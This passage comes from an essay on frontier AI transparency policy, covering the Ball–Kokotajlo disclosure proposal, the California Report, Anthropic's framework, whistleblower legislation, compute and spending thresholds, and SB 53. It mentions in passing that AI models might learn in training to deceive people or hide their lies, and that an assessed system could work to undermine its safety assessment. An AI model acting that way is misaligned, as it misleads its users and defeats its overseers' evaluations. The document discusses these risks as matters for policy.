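Another risk is false comfort. In August, Ball had described how SB 1047 might fail even if officials meant well. An agency that knew much less than the companies would issue generic guidance, the companies would tick the boxes, and then something terrible would happen because "everyone was asleep at the switch". A safety case that nobody is obliged to check could make people complacent in the same way. Steve Newman, another guest on that episode, worried about policy fatigue. Legislators might pass something modest, think they had dealt with AI, and respond too slowly when it became dangerous. Even so, he suggested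 that policies that make more information public would be a sensible first step.

Transparency does have a lower downside if the danger turns out to be small, because companies will have lost some staff time and perhaps a few secrets. If the danger is large, the downside depends on whether disclosure leads to stronger measures or replaces them. Ball and Kokotajlo hoped for different outcomes, and nothing in the article favours either.

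### Early reactions

The first published reactions were warm, but they came mostly from people who already wanted more oversight, so they are weak evidence that the proposal could win over opponents of regulation. Zvi called the article excellent within days and described its four measures as "the least you can do". Labenz found the measures very compelling and hoped they would become law. He also liked that two people who had started so far apart had worked out something concrete together.

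Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against SB 1047, responded to Zvi's praise by accusing most of the AI safety movement of wanting to centralise AI in a few "opaque, black box, oligopolistic, unaccountable big companies". He did not mention any of the proposal's four measures. Zvi was baffled, because the proposal was meant to make the biggest companies less opaque and Ball, himself an opponent of heavy regulation, had co-written it.

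Ball and Kokotajlo also share a fear of concentrated power. Kokotajlo told Labenz that he used to be "quite against" open-source AGI but had warmed to it for this reason. That brought him closer to Ball, who had fought hard for open models.

### The objection that knowing is not enough

Zvi had asked for a way to intervene because learning about a danger does not remove it. Labenz doubted that self-policing would work, given how much companies stood to gain. Wildeford later said that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

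OpenAI's testing of its o1-preview model shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. OpenAI published its tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and Transformer quoted an independent analysis of them. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Outsiders could not have spotted this weakness if OpenAI had published nothing. But the TIME proposal would let OpenAI continue without addressing the criticism.

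The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, is harsher about what companies publish. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examined five documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and concluded that the companies had no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and communicated "in ways that hide the hard problems". MIRI also thought their methods fell below the basic standards of mature industries, where the system being assessed cannot work to undermine the assessment. If that is right, a published framework could leave readers more confident than the facts justify.

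Safety cases have drawn similar criticism. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI depart from many of the basic methods of safety-critical engineering. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies built AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, the chance that they would make highly reliable safety cases for it was below 20 per cent. He also thought that no company was likely to hold back on its own just because it could not make one. A duty to publish the safety case would reveal that it was weak, but the company would probably go ahead anyway.

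Kokotajlo largely accepted the objection, which is why he wanted outside inspection and stronger rules later. Ball had given his best reply on the August podcast, before the proposal existed. He said that if OpenAI showed a new model doing something frightening, Congress would not wait years to act: "Facts will change this conversation." Disclosure would supply those facts. He pointed to the pandemic, when the American government did things within weeks that had been unthinkable.

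Calvin agreed that a frightened government would act but expected it to act badly. He thought a small group of national security officials would make the decisions without the public argument that had improved SB 1047, and would make them in a hurry, much as Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ball admitted this was "the major trade off" of waiting. Early disclosure might reduce that risk by giving officials more time, but only if companies report a capability well before it causes harm. The article sets no deadline for reporting.

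### The objection that reports lead to more rules

Some free-market critics worry less about any single disclosure requirement than about many of them accumulating. Ball had made this argument himself the day after the veto, when he wrote in Hyperdimensional that it was "all too easy" to add "yet another disclosure form, impact assessment, or box-checking requirement". He gave the example of a California rule that makes companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI. He had also attacked a bill that, as he read it, would have made an electrician write an impact study before using AI to prepare bids.

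These examples are only partly relevant because they concern rules for the many businesses that use AI. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted documents from a handful of companies, most of which already published some of them. The stronger objection is that a small reporting duty will grow. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, both Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned during the fight over the bill that regulators, once created, look for things to regulate. The TIME proposal partly avoids this problem because it needs no new regulator, although it might give the AI Safety Institute a new role.

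Ball gave a partial answer in the joint interview. He wanted companies to be free to change their safety plans when circumstances changed, as long as they updated the document or explained why they had departed from it, though he thought much of this would be hard to write into law. Kokotajlo wanted "almost no requirements" on what went into early safety cases. But neither proposed a way to keep the requirements small, such as an expiry date or a limit on what officials could ask for. Kokotajlo expected the documents to grow and hoped they would lead to weightier regulation, so a free-market critic who fears that disclosure is a first step towards it is right about what he wanted.

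Another objection is constitutional. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that SB 1047 probably violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. He was writing about the whole bill, whose duties included reporting safety incidents. Companies could try a similar argument against a law that forced them to publish model specs and safety cases. Ball and Kokotajlo did not address this in the article or the interview. Voluntary commitments would avoid the problem because the First Amendment limits only what the government can demand.

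## How support for disclosure widened during 2025

During the fight over SB 1047, supporters and opponents both cited AI companies' voluntary promises. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released an important model without the safety report that outsiders expected. These lapses strengthened the case for a legal duty to disclose, and support for one soon spread well beyond the bill's supporters.

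### Missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, but without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including tests for dangerous capabilities, on every major public release that advanced the state of the art. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for public reports on what AI systems can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them.

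About three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published a six-page card. The company called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google considered the model still a preview and planned to publish a fuller report with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". The card lacked results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for a bioweapon. Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests or was now withholding the results until a model's full release.

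OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would publish no safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The same week, OpenAI revised its safety framework. It stopped testing for persuasion and said it might release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

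Google may not have broken its word. Transformer noted that, on some readings, the White House commitments did not require a company to publish the report on the day it released the model. OpenAI's defence depended on what counts as a frontier model. Each company can settle such questions in its own favour as long as the promises are voluntary, but a law can define both "release" and "frontier". Bankston thought that if companies kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write and enforce clear transparency requirements.

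In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when reporters asked whether the institute had tested the model.

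### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders how California could support generative AI while guarding against its material risks. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill for its effect on open models. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. They released a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, reviewed the draft, though reviewers did not necessarily endorse it.

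The group took no position on any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so policy should draw on that knowledge. They also have money at stake, so outsiders need a way to check what they say. Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted developers to publish what they knew, but their article included no independent check.

Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and much of what they cited came from the companies' own safety reports. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The TIME proposal might not have required that disclosure, since Anthropic had not established that the model had a dangerous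 ability. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within months might make serious attacks about ten times cheaper. The public had been using the model for weeks before Google published any card.

The group used the internet's history to show why early disclosure matters. The internet's designers wrote its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and by the time the internet became commercial they were very hard to remove.

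The argument for verification drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, yet spent decades promoting doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. In the late 1960s, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative.

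Some commenters on the draft thought these comparisons unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues answered that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives. The cases also differ because tobacco and oil companies hid conclusions they had already reached, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know how dangerous its model is. The earlier cases are good evidence that companies may misrepresent what they know, but they are less useful for working out how to learn what nobody knows yet, which is why the group also wanted outside researchers to study the models.

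### What the California group recommended

The group wanted more disclosure in five areas: where training data comes from, how developers manage risk, how they protect model weights, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they disclose. On average, they scored 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models in use. The group included safety cases under risk management but did not list model specs.

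The group also had a better argument than Ball and Kokotajlo for why transparency should burden companies little. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and their competitors already know some of it, so publishing it would give away few secrets. The group addressed the First Amendment, which Ball and Kokotajlo had not discussed, and noted that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A list of test results would fit that description better than a safety case, which is an argument about whether a model is safe.

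On third-party assessment, the group argued that developers cannot find every risk themselves. Thousands of outside researchers with no commercial ties to the companies are willing to look. But many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, and a researcher who exposes a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. The group favoured a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, like the one that already exists for people who look for software security flaws.

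The group suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report risky but legal conduct, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. This would close the gap in the TIME proposal, under which a broken promise might not have violated any law. The group also asked whether to protect contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

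### Incident reporting

Ball and Kokotajlo had not asked companies to report incidents, but Bommasani and colleagues devoted a chapter to the subject, using the medical term "adverse event reporting." Their chapter added incident reporting to the measures that people from both sides of the SB 1047 fight were proposing. The idea had a separate origin in the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body, where some members of the group had already recommended it.

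Under their plan, developers would have to report certain harms to a government agency, and users could report them voluntarily. The agency would pass each report to whichever regulator already dealt with that kind of harm, and could share anonymised findings with other developers. The group wanted to start with a short, precise list of harms and extend it later, because agencies in other fields had asked for too much and missed the important reports among the trivial ones.

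The group admitted that such reporting systems have problems. The federal government's mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. Many people don't report even when they are required to, as they are for some reactions to vaccines. The group proposed safe harbours and other incentives as a partial answer. NASA's aviation safety reporting system, for example, keeps reports confidential.

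The California group's plan also differed from the incident reporting in SB 1047, which covered events such as the theft of a model's weights. The plan mainly addressed harm that comes to light once people are using a model, so a developer might have nothing to report if thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody had yet been harmed.

### Anthropic's framework

On 7 July 2025, Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. It would apply only to the largest developers, identified by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples of cut-offs it had discussed internally, Anthropic gave about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

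Each of these companies would have to publish a safety framework, called a "secure development framework", explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and of harm from a model acting on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The company would also have to certify that it was following the framework. When it deployed a model, it would have to publish a system card, and update the card after any substantial revision. The company could redact sensitive information from both documents. Under such a rule, Google would have had to publish its Gemini results on the day of release, if a public preview counted as deployment.

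Anthropic also wanted to make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its framework, which would address the complaint in Amodei's 2024 letter to Newsom. The ban would also help whistleblowers, because existing laws mostly protect employees who report lawbreaking, and a company that ignores its own safety policy usually breaks no law. If lying about compliance were illegal, those laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie.

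This solution is clever but limited. A company that openly admits to breaking its framework has not lied, and a vague framework is hard to break. The solution would not help an employee who notices a danger that the framework doesn't mention. The proposal's core points also did not include audits or incident reports.

Anthropic had little to lose, since it already published both documents. A law would mostly bind competitors to do the same, although Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. Anthropic argued that a law would prevent companies from ending disclosure as models grew more powerful, a restriction that would apply to Anthropic too. Its other reasons were close to those of Ball and Kokotajlo. It opposed detailed standards because testing methods go out of date within months, and it thought disclosure would help policymakers decide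 whether they needed stronger rules. But Anthropic did not mention the TIME article in its announcement, and it had views on these issues before October 2024, so the similarity is poor evidence that the article influenced it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill already before Congress would protect employees who report concerns about AI, even when nobody has lied or broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also cover reports that an employer has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national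 security. Employees would be protected even if they were mistaken, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported.

Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says courts have not read the phrase to require an imminent catastrophe. That makes it easier to satisfy than SB 1047's test, which, when the employer had broken no law, required an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

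*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of what the test would cover. A company's safety tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misdescribes the results. It is unclear whether this is illegal, so an employee fired for telling the government might have no legal remedy under current law, but the Act would give her one.

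Bullock and Arnold think the Act probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee could describe the situation Kokotajlo worried about, a model that may have learned only to hide its lies, but whether that is a substantial danger depends on forecasts that he and Ball disagree about.

The Act would protect employees who took their concerns to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager, but not those who went to the press. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration.

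The ban on waivers targets agreements like the one OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign, when he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing. Sayidali and colleagues doubt that the ban goes far enough. They want to penalise companies merely for imposing such an agreement, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does in finance, because employees who don't know it is unenforceable may stay silent. They also think it is unclear whether taking back an employee's equity would count as retaliation. The Act covers only people whom a company pays, which leaves out many academics and volunteers who test models. SB 1047 would have protected unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

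The support was unusually broad. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, lists 22 organisations that backed the bill in a letter to the Senate committee in charge of it. They include Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, as well as whistleblower, consumer and labour groups. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also led an attempt to block state AI laws, was one of the two members who introduced the companion bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold write that Ball and Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted favourably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53, which California adopted later in 2025. Those reactions were not necessarily endorsements of Grassley's bill.

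Opponents of regulation can easily accept such a law because it only requires companies not to punish people who speak to the government. Companies do not have to test, publish or delay anything. Even so, the proposal had still not received a vote in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance so far. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) endorsed the Act but insisted that Congress must never trade it for preemption.

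### Kokotajlo and the sceptics

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2027". The same month, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Many readers saw the two pieces as opposites. At a workshop that July, some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

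The result was a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement. In the eighth, on transparency, they wrote that frontier developers "should be required to be transparent about the safety measures put in place". They also wanted developers to publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe to use. Such reports amount to safety cases, though the article doesn't use that term. They wanted independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end, and called for stronger whistleblower protections and safe harbours for independent researchers.

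In the eleventh point, the authors agreed that rapid AI progress would be dangerous if it happened in secret, though they disagreed about whether AI that automates AI research would set off such progress. They wanted the public to learn quickly about trends in capabilities, the rules that companies try to instil in their models, the methods used to align and control those models, the results of relevant safety tests, and safety incidents.

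Together, these two points cover the subjects of all four measures in the TIME article and add audits, safe harbours and incident reports. They restore the outside inspection that Kokotajlo had wanted in 2024 but left out of the article with Ball. The Asterisk article is also firmer about the law, because it calls for transparency about safety measures to be required, while Ball and Kokotajlo had offered their measures as either law or voluntary commitments. It contains no draft rules and does not specify penalties, deadlines or who would choose the auditors.

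The two teams still disagreed widely about the longer term. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans was then 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project disputed six of their claims, including that people can control advanced AI well enough without solving alignment, and that policymakers can give speculative risks a lower priority. The joint article is therefore good evidence that people can want mandatory disclosure without expecting superintelligence soon, or at all.

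The Asterisk article is much weaker evidence about opponents of regulation, because Narayanan and Kapoor had no general objection to AI rules. Narayanan had reviewed the draft of the California Report. Although he and Kapoor doubted Kokotajlo's forecasts, they agreed in the article that alignment is unsolved, that governments should build their own expertise in AI, and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Ball was still the better test of whether disclosure could win over people who did object to AI rules in general. By then he had worked with the law scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan on which companies a disclosure law should cover, a question the Asterisk article left open.

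## Which companies should have to disclose

Ball and Kokotajlo asked frontier companies to disclose more but did not define "frontier". Ball and Ramakrishnan addressed that gap in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 7 July 2025. They argued that the *trigger*, the condition that brings a company under a law, should be a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than a fact about one of its models or how people use them.

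Ball had fought SB 1047, but the paper does not give Ramakrishnan's position on it. The two left the arguments over the bill's merits "mostly aside" and criticised only its trigger. The paper therefore can't count as a joint text by an opponent and a supporter of the bill, as the TIME article can. They differed over whether AI regulation should displace tort liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm) or use it, and in a note they refer readers to Ball's work on private governance and Ramakrishnan's on tort law. They also thought they might disagree about how strict the rules for large developers should be, so they took no position on that.

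### The case against regulating by use

In August 2024, Ball called it a radical step to regulate AI models rather than what people do with them. A year later, he and Ramakrishnan thought that regulating use could be more burdensome than regulating models, because it affects far more businesses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example was HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. Legislators had proposed the same framework in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans or healthcare. It defined "decision" so broadly that it included small choices leading to a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined a small business advertising a job on social media, which might have to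 write an impact assessment because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example doesn't quite fit, since they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

Rules on use also come too late for some of the dangers that worried Kokotajlo. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Legislators would also have to predict the risky uses of a technology that might create new kinds of work.

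### The case against regulating by model

SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough way to pick out the next generation of models. Nobody had shown that models above it were especially dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not object in principle to using a rough measure, since laws often do, but they argued that training compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

Ball had made this point about OpenAI's o1 after the veto. The paper added a stronger example, the smaller o1-mini. That model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other frontier developers soon copied o1's approach of spending more computing power on each answer.

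Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing power used to run it might count as training. The hardest case is a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. A legislature could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. Companies could also adjust their training to stay just below the threshold, and officials would then have to audit the training.

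A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability or tendency. But experts disagree about which tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them, and a company could avoid the law by not testing for them. The capability notices in the TIME proposal have a similar weakness, since a developer that tests less will find fewer capabilities to announce.

Some risks come from a company as a whole rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that is very good at acting on its own but has little information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has a lot. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. These are the paper's best examples because a better compute threshold would not address these risks.

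### Why company spending might work better

American law often regulates companies rather than products when the products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI developers were more like banks than drug makers, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse or manipulate a model after release. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a drug maker does later rarely makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

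Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current year. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and noted that a law could count spending on computing power instead. Anthropic's transparency proposal, published the same day, used a similar figure as an example.

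A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets officials concentrate on the five to ten American companies that the paper counted at the frontier. Legislators can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods. Spending, like compute, is only a rough measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan answered that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often. That is plausible, but a fixed dollar figure can go out of date too. Their definition of the research that counts is also open to argument, because it depends on whether the company is trying to build a model with abilities comparable to or better than typical human cognition. A company like Google would have to separate that work from the rest of its AI research.

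A developer might split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. Such a split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They also considered a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law, including its security and management. They thought this could be a sensible step towards a spending trigger, though it would keep some of the problems of counting compute. California's SB 53, signed later in 2025, similarly uses compute to determine which developers it covers and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

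### What a covered company might have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan described a range of possible duties for AI companies. At the strict end, companies would need licences and constant inspection, as nuclear power stations do. In the middle, they might have to write risk management plans, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for their riskiest decisions. At the light end, they would only have to disclose information. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not choose among these options, and said only that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem prudent and warranted".

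Even so, its examples would fill two gaps in the TIME proposal, which set no deadline for reporting a new capability. Under these examples, a company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, including unreleased ones, and how it had looked for them. It might also have to report before making a change likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Companies would have less incentive to avoid testing, because they would have to reveal that they had stopped.

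The second gap concerned model specs. A law that requires a spec for every new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a company should instead make sure a current, published spec covers each model it offers to the public. It could write one spec for all of them or several.

They presented these views "in an exploratory rather than dogmatic spirit", accepting that they could be mistaken and that rules on models or uses might deserve a larger role. They were fairly confident only that company-based rules should play a significant part.

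### Four companies under three triggers

The table shows how the differences would affect particular companies. It takes its compute and revenue thresholds from SB 53, treating each as if it were a law's only trigger, and its spending threshold from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

| Developer | Trained a model above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion |
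|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with many small models | No | Yes, if the models sell well | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown to outsiders | No, while it has nothing to sell | Yes, if its budget is that large |
| Character.AI | Unlikely | Only with very high sales | Unlikely |
| Small firm with a cheap, capable open model | No | No | No |

The clearest argument against relying on compute alone is that a large laboratory could run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw no reason to assume this is safer than running one big model.

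Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of why revenue shouldn't determine which companies have to disclose. The company spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that the public obviously has an interest in how such a company handles the risks, but he didn't want to make it publish a model spec for a product nobody can use.

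Character.AI makes popular companion chatbots, but Ball doubted that it spent enough on research to meet a spending threshold. Exempting it may be right for a safety framework on catastrophic risk but is wrong for a model spec, since parents may well want to know how a chatbot is supposed to treat their children. In a federal bill he drafted, Ball therefore used research spending to determine which companies must make safety disclosures and the number of users to determine which must disclose model specs.

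None of the three triggers covers a cheap open model. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, and Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded it. They wrote that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, company-based rules might not be enough, and "we do not have any very good answer". In their view, strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They preferred heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They still thought the largest developers would need rules of their own, because the newest dangers would probably appear at those companies first.

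### New evidence on the 10^26 line

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could only guess which models were below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Outsiders learned more on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that.

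This comparison depends on Anthropic's figure covering most of the training that the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other "material modifications", according to the law firm Davis Polk. Anthropic's figure also includes the stages after the original run, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. So most of the year's Claude models appear to be below California's threshold even on its broad definition. They would also have been below SB 1047's main threshold. Doubt remains about the harder cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan listed, such as computing power used to generate training data.

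SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. One model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same LessWrong post, thought Anthropic's largest models were probably above it. If so, the company would have to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a separate report only for each new *frontier* model, so Anthropic could legally release a model below the line without one, even if that model was among the best in the world. A developer that kept every model below the line would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The European Union's line is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above that line but below California's. In New York and Illinois, whose laws AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's, coverage depends on what each law counts as training.

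Outsiders can't check any of this. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's article, he thought that several of them were probably below 10^26. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator that relies on public information could easily misjudge which models the law covers.

Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its criteria include that the definitions should be simple, apply early and allow people outside the company to verify them. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue and total research spending are easier to verify for a publicly traded company, which must publish audited accounts, but not necessarily for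 a private one like Safe Superintelligence.

Lowering the compute threshold would revive the older complaint that such thresholds cover too many companies. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models might cross even the 10^26 threshold as computing technology improved. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 and that he said Anthropic had written. He thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

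At the end of November, Sacks said the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that this figure was far too high for most of the year's Claude models. A threshold of 10^26 therefore excludes some of the best models, while one of 10^25 may eventually include companies that nobody considers frontier developers. A spending threshold would avoid that choice, because a laboratory that trains its models efficiently may still spend billions on research.

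## California's SB 53 compared with the 2024 proposal

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. The new law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on the risks of their models at release. It is similar in aim to Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal but omits most of their specific requests, and the legislature's analyses credit other sources for the law's provisions.

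### From a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law

SB 53 began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. Wiener had kept both from SB 1047. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May. The bill did not yet require any disclosure, so the vote does not show support for it.

Wiener added disclosure requirements to SB 53 on 9 July, three weeks after the California Report came out. He announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

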